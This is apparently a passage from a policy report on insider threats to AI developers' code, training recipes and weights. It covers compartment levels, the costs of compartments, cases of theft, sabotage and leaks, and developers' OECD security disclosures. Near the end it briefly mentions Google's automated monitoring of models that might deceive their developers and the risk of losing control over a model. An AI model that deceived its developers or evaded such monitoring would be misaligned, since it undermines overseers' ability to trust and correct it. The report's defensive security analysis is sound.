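The study defines five cumulative insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), based on the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. A developer can protect its weights at a higher level than its insights, for example with weights at level 4 and insights at level 2.

ISL3 and higher levels rely on formal compartments, each a body of information with its own list of people who may see it. The table shows some of the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe.

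| Level | Repositories | Documents | Conversations | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Staff must sign in, but any employee can read any team's code | Macros off by default in office software | Encrypted and logged company chat | Nondisclosure agreements that cover insights |
| ISL2 | Access by role, limited to teams that need it | Secure disposal of paper and devices | No sensitive insights by text message or personal email | Security training, exit procedures, whistleblower protection |
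| ISL3 | Compartments with codewords, and logs of what passes between them | Sensitivity labels, watermarks, clean desks | Training on what may cross compartment boundaries | Background screening, spot checks, software that flags unusual behavior |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and two people for the most sensitive insights | Copies that expire and carry a mark unique to the recipient | Soundproof rooms for the most sensitive discussions | Travel approval, reporting of relationships, searches on leaving |
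| ISL5 | Physically separate facilities with no outside network | Transfers by hand under a two-person rule | Only inside approved secure areas | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who helps choose training data. She wants to know how the efficiency of another team's training recipe depends on the data. With no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL1, she opens the other team's repository and reads the recipe. At ISL2, her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary.

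At ISL3, someone inside the compartment writes the requester a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the monitoring system raises an alert because their two groups have never exchanged material before. ISL4 adds a second approver and a unique mark on the requester's copy, so that investigators could trace a leak to her. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who can't see the technical content, and the answer arrives on removable media.

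From ISL2 upward, Dr. Chen depends on a summary written by someone who may not know exactly what she needs. If the summary leaves out an important detail, she has to ask again, which at ISL5 means repeating the whole procedure.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that most leading developers might already have the ISL1 and ISL2 measures, because these match established industry practice. They do not report inspecting any developer, and in their conclusion they say only that many organizations have probably either adopted the measures or should want to.

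That judgment is more convincing for ISL1 than for ISL2. Encrypted disks and sign-in systems are easy to buy, but ISL2 also requires managers to share sensitive research only with the teams that need it, which the same paper calls a meaningful departure from the open sharing that is the norm at many organizations. The paper is also inconsistent about when a compartment needs a formal list of authorized people. Its summary includes these lists in ISL2, but its detailed appendix introduces them at ISL3.

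### Ways to divide the code

Restricting certain folders within one shared repository is the least disruptive way to limit reading, because engineers can still change a function and everything that depends on it in a single pull request. But Git read access covers the whole repository, so on GitHub or GitLab anyone who can copy part of it can copy all of it. Naming code owners for a folder only controls who approves changes there. Some other version control systems can restrict reading by folder, but the restriction fails if a code search tool indexes the folder for everyone or the build system copies its contents into a package that all staff can open.

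Giving each project its own repository fits the permission systems of GitHub and GitLab better. Suppose the invented developer's 40 training engineers are split into four projects of ten. Letting each engineer read only her own project, instead of all four, cuts the number of engineer-project pairs with read access from 160 (40 × 4) to 40.

In practice, some engineers need to see all four projects. If there are eight of them, the total is 8 × 4 + 32 = 64, and an intruder who takes over a random engineer's account has a 20 percent chance of getting all the code. If the 15 administrators can also read everything, 23 of the 55 accounts give access to all the code, and the intruder's chance with a random account is about 42 percent. Letting administrators manage the repositories without reading them would therefore lower that chance considerably.

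Separate repositories make it harder to change several projects at once. If one team renames a function that other teams use, each must update its own code, and the versions may not match for a while. A team can instead supply its work as a finished program that colleagues run without seeing the source. This is the closest equivalent to the restricted interfaces for weights, and it works well until the program has a fault that only its authors can investigate.

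A developer can also keep sensitive values, most obviously passwords and keys, out of the code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat RAND's 2024 figure that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub contain an unprotected secret. Git keeps earlier versions, so deleting a key in a later commit doesn't help, and the developer has to replace the key.

The same method can protect part of a training recipe. All 40 engineers might see that the program mixes ten sources of data, while the proportions are in a restricted file that the program reads when a run starts. ISL3 includes a similar measure, in which the company's systems assemble sensitive components only for the job that needs them, then remove them or restrict access. An engineer who can edit the program could still make it print the proportions to a log, so the developer also has to restrict the logs and have someone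 review any code that handles the proportions.

These divisions don't stop people from talking or sharing documents. A need-to-know group covers everything about a project, including its chat channels, documents and meetings, and someone decides who may join. Ideally, the same membership list controls the repository, so removing someone from the project ends all their access at once. Otherwise, a company may restrict its code but leave a full explanation of it in a document that all 300 staff can open.

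### Compartments at AI developers

Public information about need-to-know groups comes mostly from the press, which relies heavily on unnamed sources. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* attributes this report to several people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) repeats reporting that the changes sped up after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a rival model that January.

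According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, OpenAI used a system called "information tenting," in which only staff formally "read in" to a project could see or discuss it. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only employees cleared for o1, a reasoning model codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it in shared office space. One person told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing," and the company later refined the approach. In a much more general statement, a spokesperson said OpenAI was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs," and the company denied that it was reacting to a particular breach.

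In late 2026, NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cited five people familiar with the matter, who said anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian summary of Reuters reporting, added that much of the code was in one shared repository and that staff could find some research documents on GitHub and Slack. AI agents made this broad access more worrying because they can search large amounts of material quickly. OpenAI replied that its most sensitive projects are in separate systems with restricted access, and that the shared repository holds neither all its critical information nor its model weights.

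Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI restricted access to a few important projects and left most of its code open to many engineers. OpenAI would then meet ISL2's need-to-know rule for some of its research and possibly not for the rest, depending on what it considers sensitive. It is unclear how many projects are kept outside the shared repository, or whether the sources were describing current conditions. The arrangements may also be changing. An unnamed person cited by NDTV said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure.

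*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times article carrying Wall Street Journal reporting, describes Anthropic's agreement to give "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in categories it said had a high risk of leaking, such as "model architectures." The exception shows that Anthropic considers this information especially sensitive, but not which of its own employees can see it.

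Much less seems to be public about Google DeepMind. Google keeps most of its source code in one central repository, but such a repository can have restricted folders, so Google engineers can't necessarily all read the code that trains its models.

### What compartments cost

Teams that can't see each other's work may rebuild each other's code and repeat experiments that another team already knows have failed. Failed experiments rarely appear in the finished code, so an engineer who later gets access to the repository may still not learn about them.

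Restricting access to code also slows debugging, because a fault in training can show up far from its cause. Suppose a model's scores fall after the data team changes a filter. An engineer who can read the data team's code as well as her own might find the change in an afternoon. If she can read only her own, she first has to rule out a fault there and then persuade the data team to check theirs.

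Splitting 40 engineers into four projects of ten also leaves fewer possible reviewers for each change. An engineer can ask nine colleagues instead of 39, and perhaps only two or three of them know that part of the code, so the same people keep reviewing each other. The split does make collusion harder, since two dishonest engineers placed at random have only a 9 in 39 chance, about 23 percent, of being in the same project. But honest mistakes are far more common than conspiracies, so losing informed reviewers probably matters more from day to day.

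The highest level, ISL5, also restricts whom a developer can employ on its most sensitive work, because it limits certain insights to people cleared under a single national system, such as cleared US persons. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a government order that gives some idea of the disruption this could cause. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on June 30. The order covered the models and not their code, but a clearance rule for code would also exclude foreign engineers, possibly permanently.

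Compartments may also make staff less likely to notice a safety problem, because engineers can't object to designs they haven't seen. In a 2026 dispute, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher, Hindustan Times reported. The three dispute OpenAI's account and say they had raised concerns inside the company about possible new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out."

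Because the facts are disputed, the case can't show that secrecy suppressed a warning. But if the researchers' account is right, they could raise the concern only because they knew about the designs. A developer could give a safety researcher access to every compartment, but anyone trying to steal the code would then have a strong reason to target that person. ISL5 would also generally rule this out, because it limits people in the most sensitive compartments to one compartment or a closely related set. Outside evaluators may not solve this problem either, since METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share from a pilot inside the company.

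### The security case

The main argument for compartments is that they limit what an engineer learns. The developer can later close her account to stop her from reading more, but she will still remember what she has read.

Compartments can also make theft easier to notice. An engineer who opens 12 repositories that she is allowed to read may look like she is doing her job, but if she has to request access to 12 compartments, somebody can ask why. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this point about an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service, who would leave a trail of signed agreements and logged requests.

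A company could lose a lot if its training code were stolen. The same study cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year's progress cuts the computing power needed to roughly a third. The estimate overstates what a thief would gain from one company, because it covers the whole field and much of that progress was public.

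Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts generally agreed that strong security was both necessary and expensive, whichever point they stressed. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption at a particular company, and neither side has good measurements. The study lists only one of its 20 participants as an expert in AI research, and most of the others came from security fields, so its findings are better evidence of how attackers could obtain an idea than of how compartments would affect researchers.

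Experience in other industries gives only limited evidence of how much compartments slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that security-conscious companies in defense contracting and regulated industries already maintain measures like those at ISL3. This shows that a company can operate under such rules, but they don't compare research output with and without compartments. The most direct evidence from an AI developer is the staff complaints about OpenAI's tents, which are secondhand and anonymous. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by NDTV, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security," but that is an opinion about competition and doesn't measure the slowdown from compartments.

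The easiest restriction to justify is therefore removing access for people who don't work on training. At the hypothetical developer, this closes the training repository to 245 of 320 accounts without cutting any engineers off from code they share with teammates. Also limiting which parts of the code each of the 40 training engineers can read gives further protection against a dishonest colleague or a stolen account, but it slows the people who most need to read the code. A developer has better reason to do that for a few unusually valuable projects than for all its training code.

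## What have leaks, thefts and tampering cases shown?

For almost a year, a Google engineer copied confidential files about the company's AI data centers to a personal account. His job gave him access to the files. Other known cases involve an intern on a shared computing cluster, researchers who received weights under a license, a customer's employee, and companies that left working keys in public code.

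The Google case went to trial, so a jury has tested part of the prosecutors' account. Accounts of most of the other cases come from a company's statement or one side of a lawsuit.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to develop software for the data centers where it trains and runs large AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that manages it, and the models it supports. Prosecutors alleged that he began uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account on May 21, 2022, and continued periodically until May 2, 2023.

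The files covered hardware and software used to train AI models. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) lists detailed designs for Google's own AI chips, software that coordinates thousands of chips, and a custom networking card.

Accounts of how much Linwei Ding took vary widely. The first indictment alleged more than 500 files. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that a second indictment in 2025 raised this to more than 1,000, and that prosecutors presented evidence at trial about more than 2,000 pages. According to The Wire China, he was accused of taking 105 trade secrets in over 1,200 documents totaling more than 14,000 pages. The jury's verdict covered seven counts of trade secret theft, so it doesn't confirm the larger totals.

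Google had software to detect confidential data leaving its network. Prosecutors alleged that Ding disguised the material before uploading it, and that the software missed it.

A limit on outgoing data would probably not have stopped him either. He uploaded 14,000 pages over 346 days, or about 40 pages a day. If each page was 100 kilobytes, which is a guess, he uploaded about 4 megabytes a day. RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would have let that through in about ten hours.

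According to the indictment, Google discovered the uploads in late December 2023, about 19 months after the first one. It searched Ding's network history after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own AI company. He had already resigned, and earlier that month he had downloaded the files from the cloud account to a personal computer.

Other signs, taken together, might have raised suspicion. Prosecutors said that a Chinese startup offered Ding the post of chief technology officer in June 2022, and that he spent nearly five months in China from that October, attending investor meetings for the company. They also alleged that in December 2023 he let another employee scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China. A badge reader records only that a badge was scanned. Comparing those records with his login locations might have exposed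 the deception, but different departments often keep the two kinds of record.

In January 2026, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced that a jury had convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage as well as the seven of theft. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reported that in August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft. He found insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

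On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

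Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that the judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and imposed a sentence above the standard range of zero to six months. The sentence is still a small fraction of the ten-year maximum for a single count. It might not do much to deter an employee who expects a similar theft to help them start a valuable company.

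### Xuechen Li and xAI

xAI's lawsuit against its former engineer Xuechen Li describes a much faster copy and a much faster discovery. No court has yet decided whether the central claims are true. In xAI's *Complaint* (2025), the company says that Li joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped develop and train Grok. It describes his access as "restricted and controlled," but also says that he had access to, and responsibility for, components across its entire technology.

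Both descriptions can be true of a small company, where one engineer's job may cover most of the system. Least privilege then restricts very little. Access that suited a team of 20 can also remain in place as the company grows, because there is no obvious moment to take permissions away from a founding engineer.

xAI alleges the following sequence. On July 25, 2025, Li copied confidential files from his company laptop to storage he controlled. He received the proceeds of a share sale the same day, which brought his total from two sales to about $7 million. He resigned on July 28, having accepted a job at OpenAI, and on his last day, August 1, signed a statement that he had returned all company material. On August 11, xAI found the copying during a routine review of logs from its security software.

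That is 17 days after the copying and ten days after he left. xAI describes the software as designed to detect and prevent data from leaving, so by its own account the software recorded the transfer but didn't stop it, and nobody acted on the record until then. A review of his recent transfers on the day he resigned would have found the copying after three days, while he still worked there. Instead, xAI says it relied on the signed statement and let him leave without further investigation. Such a statement helps in a later lawsuit, but it doesn't protect a company from someone willing to lie.

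Finding the transfer didn't get the files back. According to xAI, Li admitted in two meetings, with his lawyer present, that he had taken files and tried to hide it. He then agreed to give the company access to his accounts. But xAI says he had changed the password to the most important account on August 11, after receiving its demand letter, and that his lawyer said Li couldn't remember the new password.

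The complaint alleges that he took "cutting-edge AI technologies" but doesn't identify particular files. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of the "entire code base."

On September 2, 2025, Judge Rita Lin ordered Li to surrender his devices and accounts temporarily for a forensic search. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) also barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its material was gone. A court can grant temporary relief like this without deciding who is right, and its effectiveness depends on finding every copy.

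xAI separately sued OpenAI and lost. Lin dismissed that case for the second time in June 2026 without leave to amend, holding that asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. The ruling left open whether Li took anything. heise's *AI secrets*, reporting on the dismissal, described the lawsuit against him and an FBI investigation as ongoing.

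### An intern who interfered with training

Fewer tampering cases than thefts have become public. In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said it had fired an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected, and that online claims that the incident involved more than 8,000 processors and caused millions of dollars in losses were greatly exaggerated. In November, the press reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, over unauthorized changes to code.

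These are the company's claims, and its statement gave little technical detail. An intern on a research team would normally need permission to start training runs, but not to affect other people's. If he could affect them, the likely weakness was a shared system on which one user's changes reached everyone. In that case, separating the teams' jobs would have helped, even if he kept all the access he needed for his own work.

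Code review might also have helped if the cluster had run only approved code, but few research teams would accept that rule for every experiment. Google exempts the iterative development of machine learning code from its check on what may run. The ByteDance case suggests that such an exemption could lead to harm at a company whose other controls are weaker.

Sabotage of training is also hard to recognize, because training runs often fail and a team whose results get worse will first look for its own bug. The team can rule out tampering sooner if the system records a digital fingerprint of the code each run used, so that someone can check it against the code the team meant to run.

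### Weights that recipients passed on

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial license. About a week later, someone posted a copy on a public file-sharing network. Each approved researcher had a complete copy on machines that Meta didn't control, so only the license restricted further copying.

The models were also easy to move. The largest had 65 billion parameters, or 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. A 100-megabit-per-second connection can send that in about three hours.

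In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, and users noticed its answers resembled those of a model from Mistral, a French developer. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an overenthusiastic employee of an early-access customer. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a copy came from.

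A watermark can help a developer find out which customer leaked a model, and customers who know about it may be more careful, but it doesn't bring the weights back. Meta and Mistral learned of their leaks quickly, but only because whoever leaked the weights published them. If a recipient had quietly sold a copy to one buyer, neither company would have had any sign of it.

Each company's earlier decision to hand over files was the one that mattered. Meta could have let researchers query the models on its own servers instead, which would have protected the weights but prevented much of the research the release was meant to support.

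### Keys left in public code

Some credentials for model repositories have been exposed because their owners published them in code. In December 2023, Lasso Security reported that it had searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face tokens, tested what each one allowed, and found 1,681 that still worked. Of these, 655 allowed writing as well as reading, and 77 of those gave write access to organizations' repositories, including ones that held well-known models such as Meta's Llama 2 and EleutherAI's Pythia.

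Anyone who found one of those tokens could have replaced a model that many other people download. Lasso, which reported the exposure, didn't claim that anyone had done this. The exposure was still more serious than a leaked password to a private test account, because a replaced model would have harmed everyone who trusted the organization's name.

In November 2025, the security company Wiz looked at companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI businesses, and reported verified leaks of secrets on GitHub at 65 percent of them. It searched current files, older versions and staff members' own accounts. Almost half of its warnings failed to reach the company or got no reply.

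Both firms sell security products and benefit from alarming results. Their counts are easier to trust than an opinion survey, since a token either works or doesn't, but a working token may not give access to anything important. Wiz counted a company with one minor exposed key the same as one that exposed its private models, so its percentage measures how common the mistake is and gives little indication of the harm.

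The two searches suggest that the mistake may happen when an employee pastes a key into a script for convenience and later publishes the script, perhaps from a personal account that the employer doesn't scan. Most such mistakes would do little harm if each token could read only one repository and expired after a week.

### Mistakes and intrusions through published software

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI programming tool. A release included a file from which outsiders could reconstruct the source, roughly half a million lines. People noticed the same day and copied the code widely. Anthropic attributed the leak to human error in packaging the release and said it had exposed no customer data or credentials. The leak did not include the code that trains the company's models.

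The person or system that published the release needed permission to publish, so narrower access would not have helped. Source code review might not have helped either, because reviewers look at changes to the program and the problem was in the finished package. A developer can guard against this by using an automated check or a second person to compare each package's contents with a list of what it should contain.

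Third-party software can also expose a developer's repositories. In August 2025, somebody published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. These versions collected credentials from the computers of people who installed them, and attackers then used stolen GitHub credentials to make private repositories public. The victims came from across the software industry. An AI developer whose engineers used Nx would have faced the same danger, even if its membership lists were correct. The damage would have depended on how many projects the affected engineer could open, including any they still had access to from earlier teams.

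### Which controls would have helped

The table compares the cases with five kinds of control. The entries are judgments based on public information, and the Li and ByteDance rows assume that the companies' allegations are true.

| Case | Project membership | Code review | Two-party authorization | Limits on outgoing data | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Partly, if he didn't need the chip designs | No | Only for files that required approval | Little, because the files were small | Found the copying after about 19 months |
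| Li, xAI | Little, because his job covered most of the system | No | Possibly, for copying in bulk | Little, if he took mainly code | Found the copying after 17 days |
| ByteDance intern | Yes, if it kept him out of other teams' jobs | Yes, if the cluster ran only approved code | Possibly, for changes to shared systems | No | Could have shortened the disruption |
| LLaMA | No, once recipients had copies | No | No | No | Only after publication |
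| Miqu | No, once the customer had a copy | No | No | No | Only after publication |
| Exposed tokens | Yes, with narrower tokens | Partly, if reviewers spot the key | Yes, for changes to a published model | Partly, for large private models | Yes, by scanning for keys |
| Claude Code | No | Partly, if it covers the finished package | Yes, before publication | No | Outsiders noticed the same day |
| Nx | Yes, by reducing what each account reaches | No, for code the victim only installs | Yes, for making a repository public | Little, for code | Yes, if somebody acts at once |

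Least privilege would not have stopped the alleged theft at xAI, because Li's work required the access. It would not have prevented the LLaMA and Miqu leaks either, because the recipients needed the weights for uses the developers had agreed to. It also would not have prevented the Claude Code release, because somebody has to be able to publish software.

Ding needed access to the software he was writing, but it is less clear that he needed detailed designs for chips and networking cards. Google may have had a good reason to share them, since software that manages chips has to suit the chips. If Google had no such reason, requiring separate permission for the designs would have reduced what he took but not prevented the theft.

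Code review does little in most of these rows because it only controls changes. Two-party authorization might have helped less in practice than the table suggests, since a request from Ding for a design document would probably have looked routine. Requiring approval to move files off the company's systems would have helped more, because neither man had a work reason to do that.

Monitoring is the control that companies could most clearly have used better. Google and xAI both had records of the copying before anyone looked at them. The two cases also suggest an easy improvement: when employees resign, review what they have copied over the past year or more before their last day. That would have found Li's transfer in time. It would have made almost no difference in Ding's case, because he resigned only days before Google discovered his uploads by another route.

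### The cases that nobody sees

A list of known cases leaves out every theft that nobody discovered and every attempt that a control stopped. Both omissions distort it.

Known cases probably overrepresent careless thieves, who are easier to catch. Suppose that 100 people steal from AI developers, and companies catch half of the 20 who are careless but only 5 percent of the 80 who are careful. The public could then learn of at most 14 cases, and ten of them, or 71 percent, would involve careless thieves. These numbers are invented, but the real cases fit the pattern. Ding promoted his company at a conference, Li allegedly copied files three days before resigning, and the people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu posted them where anyone could look. A spy who stays in the job and sells nothing in public would probably not appear among the known cases.

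Companies also choose what to reveal. The Ding and Li cases became public through the courts, but a company that discovers a theft may prefer to settle it privately. ByteDance commented on its intern only after rumors had spread. Exposed keys are overrepresented among known cases because security firms can find them without the company's help, while outsiders can't search a private network for evidence of a dishonest engineer.

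Leaving out blocked attempts makes controls look worse than they are. If one developer stops 95 of 100 attempts and another stops none of five, each has five thefts, and anyone counting only thefts would rate them equally secure. This list also includes no case of an intruder stealing weights from a developer's own servers. That could mean that the protections around weights work, that few people have tried, or that a theft has gone undetected.

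## What do AI developers disclose about their own controls?

Outsiders usually have to rely on what a developer publishes to learn how many people can copy its model weights. Most developers describe their security in blog posts and safety policies, each in its own terms. The closest thing to a common questionnaire is the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has run it since February 2025. Organizations use it to report how they follow a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency.

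One question in the original form covers access control. It has five parts: how the organization assesses cybersecurity risks, how it protects its most valuable secrets, how it handles vulnerabilities, how often it reviews its security measures, and whether it has a program to detect insider threats. The second part gives "limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights" as an example and also mentions algorithms, servers and datasets.

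The question doesn't cover how many people have access, who approves a request, or when a manager last checked the list of people with access. A developer can answer all five parts of the question without giving these facts, so omitting them isn't necessarily evasion.

### Who reports and who checks

Reporting to the OECD is voluntary, and the first round drew 25 reports. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, Japanese companies such as NEC, KDDI, NTT and Rakuten, and other organizations, including a preparatory school in South Korea. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not take part. On October 2, 2026, the OECD published 31 more reports, including new ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, NEC, KDDI, NTT and Rakuten.

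The OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true. Under its rules for the first version, each organization had to attest that its information was accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then confirmed that the organization was based in an eligible country, that it had answered every question and that its links worked. According to the disclaimer now published with the reports, the OECD doesn't review, screen or verify submissions before publication.

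The first version's rules allowed the OECD to remove an organization from its list for acting inconsistently with its report. But they assigned nobody to look for such cases, and outsiders can't inspect a company's access lists. A false answer would probably be discovered only through a lawsuit, a leak or a former employee who compared the report with what she had seen at work.

The answers can also be out of date. The same rules required a new report at least every 12 months, but almost 18 months passed between OpenAI and Anthropic's April 2025 reports and their next ones. The OECD was revising the form for part of that time, which may explain the delay. Even a yearly report would miss many changes, since a developer's access list can change whenever someone joins or changes teams.

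### Six answers compared

The OECD publishes each organization's answers as a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*. The table compares what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and two Japanese AI companies, ABEJA and Preferred Networks, disclosed about security in their 2025 reports. Anthropic's answer only refers readers to its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its practices, so Anthropic's row shows the hub's contents as of July 2026.

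| | Access rule | Assets named | Who approves access | What it reviews, and how often | Outside check | Insider threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only people whose roles require it | Unreleased weights | Not stated | Security controls, continuously | Independent audit at least yearly | Dedicated team |
| Anthropic (hub) | Two-party controls and validation of each user | Models | Two parties, not identified | Threat models, regularly | Independent assessors, no interval given | Not among its listed cybersecurity safeguards |
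| Google | None stated for weights | Frontier models | Not stated | Security evaluations, routinely | Outside experts may take part | Dedicated team |
| Amazon | Refers to its safety framework | Refers to its safety framework | Not stated | Refers to its safety framework | Refers to its safety framework | Refers to its safety framework |
| ABEJA | Depends on the importance of the asset | Information assets in general | Not stated | Security measures, at least yearly | None named | Internal rules against them |
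| Preferred Networks | Varies by product | Products | Not stated | Policy, yearly as scheduled | Third-party evaluation of products when necessary | Monitoring of logs and permission changes |

None of the six says how often managers check whether each person still needs access. The reviews in the table cover security measures or policies, and a company can review its policy every year without removing access from people who no longer need it.

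OpenAI gave the clearest rule, telling the OECD that it grants access only to "individuals whose roles require it." This is the principle of least privilege, but hundreds of people could still qualify, as Nevo's 2024 estimate suggests. OpenAI could have improved its answer by mentioning AccessManager's approvals and expiring grants, which it had already described publicly.

OpenAI's rule also covers only weights. The company said it handles other "sensitive assets" within appropriately secured infrastructure. That statement does not specify how many engineers can read its training code. Staff later told the press that the code was widely readable, which would not have broken the rule.

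Google mostly described company-wide security, including round-the-clock monitoring, an insider-threat team and its early adoption of zero-trust architecture. It said that it develops, trains and stores its frontier models on its own infrastructure, but did not say which employees can reach them there. That infrastructure may well keep outsiders away, but unless Google discloses the limits on employees' access, the public cannot judge how easily an insider in Linwei Ding's position could take a model.

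Anthropic's and Amazon's answers depend on other documents. In April 2025, Anthropic pointed readers to a section of its hub called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards." By July 2026, the hub had a section called "Cybersecurity Safeguards," whose eight items didn't mention insider threats. Anyone who follows the reference today finds text that Anthropic has revised since it signed the report, and a working link wouldn't reveal the change. The revision doesn't mean that Anthropic had ended its work on insider threats. The hub's statement about two-party controls appears under the heading of external testing, so it's unclear whether it describes all access to the models.

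The two smaller companies, ABEJA and Preferred Networks, gave short answers. ABEJA publishes its advanced models in a public repository, so keeping their finished weights secret matters less than controlling who can alter them before release. Its answer doesn't address that control. ABEJA has internal rules that prohibit insider threats, but the rules alone don't help it detect someone who breaks them. Preferred Networks was the only one of the six companies to mention monitoring changes to permissions. This monitoring could reveal that an administrator has mistakenly given all staff access to a project.

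A report's length is a poor guide to how much it reveals about access. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon's submission at 23 pages and ABEJA's at 10. Yet ABEJA's single sentence on access is more informative than Amazon's security answer, which gives no access rule and refers to an appendix elsewhere.

### What a true answer can leave out

None of the six security answers mentions project membership on a code platform or company-managed staff accounts. The Anthropic hub lists single sign-on, SCIM and role-based permissions as features for business customers, but this list doesn't describe how Anthropic's own engineers sign in.

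Suppose a developer reported that only project members can open its training repository and that they all sign in with company accounts. If true, this would rule out some weaknesses. An accountant couldn't read the code just because he works there, and the company could disable a departing engineer's account without her cooperation.

But the statement would be true whether the project had 60 accounts or 75, and even if someone invited all 300 staff, because they would then all be members. A reader also couldn't tell from it how many members are administrators, whether an old deploy key still works, or how many laptops hold a copy of the code.

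Different rules might apply to the weights. The invented developer keeps them in a storage bucket, and a separate administrator grants access to it. A careful answer about the repository could therefore lead readers to assume that the company protects its weights the same way.

The developer could fix most of this by publishing a few numbers. It could state that on June 30, 75 accounts could read the training repository, belonging to 40 engineers, 15 administrators and 20 programs, and that nobody got access by default. It could give the same figures for the weights. This would take no more space than the original answer, and readers could compare the figures with next year's.

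### Promises in safety frameworks

The large developers make more specific commitments in their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. These commitments often apply only once a model reaches a certain capability level, so a reader has to know both the model's level and what the developer promises at that level.

Amazon told the OECD that it puts appropriate safeguards in place before deploying any model that reaches one of its critical thresholds. That commitment doesn't establish who can copy the model before release, and a capable checkpoint is worth stealing as soon as it exists, which may be months earlier. Amazon's general security controls apply during that period, and its framework provides for evaluations during training, so the company could find out early that a model needs more protection.

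OpenAI said in its 2025 report that models rated "High" need sufficient safeguards before deployment, while models rated "Critical" need them before further development. The requirement for "Critical" models can protect weights while engineers are still working on them. In August 2026, as OpenAI tightened security around Astra, SiliconANGLE reported that the company planned stronger protection against theft, particularly by encrypting the weights. How much encryption limits insiders depends on who can use the keys.

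OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers security risk management in a separate chapter of about two pages. Another chapter covers safety mitigations and the risks they address, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Separating the two makes sense because training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't protect its weights.

Google also ties protection of weights to particular dangers. It told the OECD that its Frontier Safety Framework includes security measures against weight theft for models whose misuse could cause severe harm. It described automated monitoring instead for models that might deceive their developers. Google called the measures for each capability level provisional and said other considerations could lead it to apply stricter ones.

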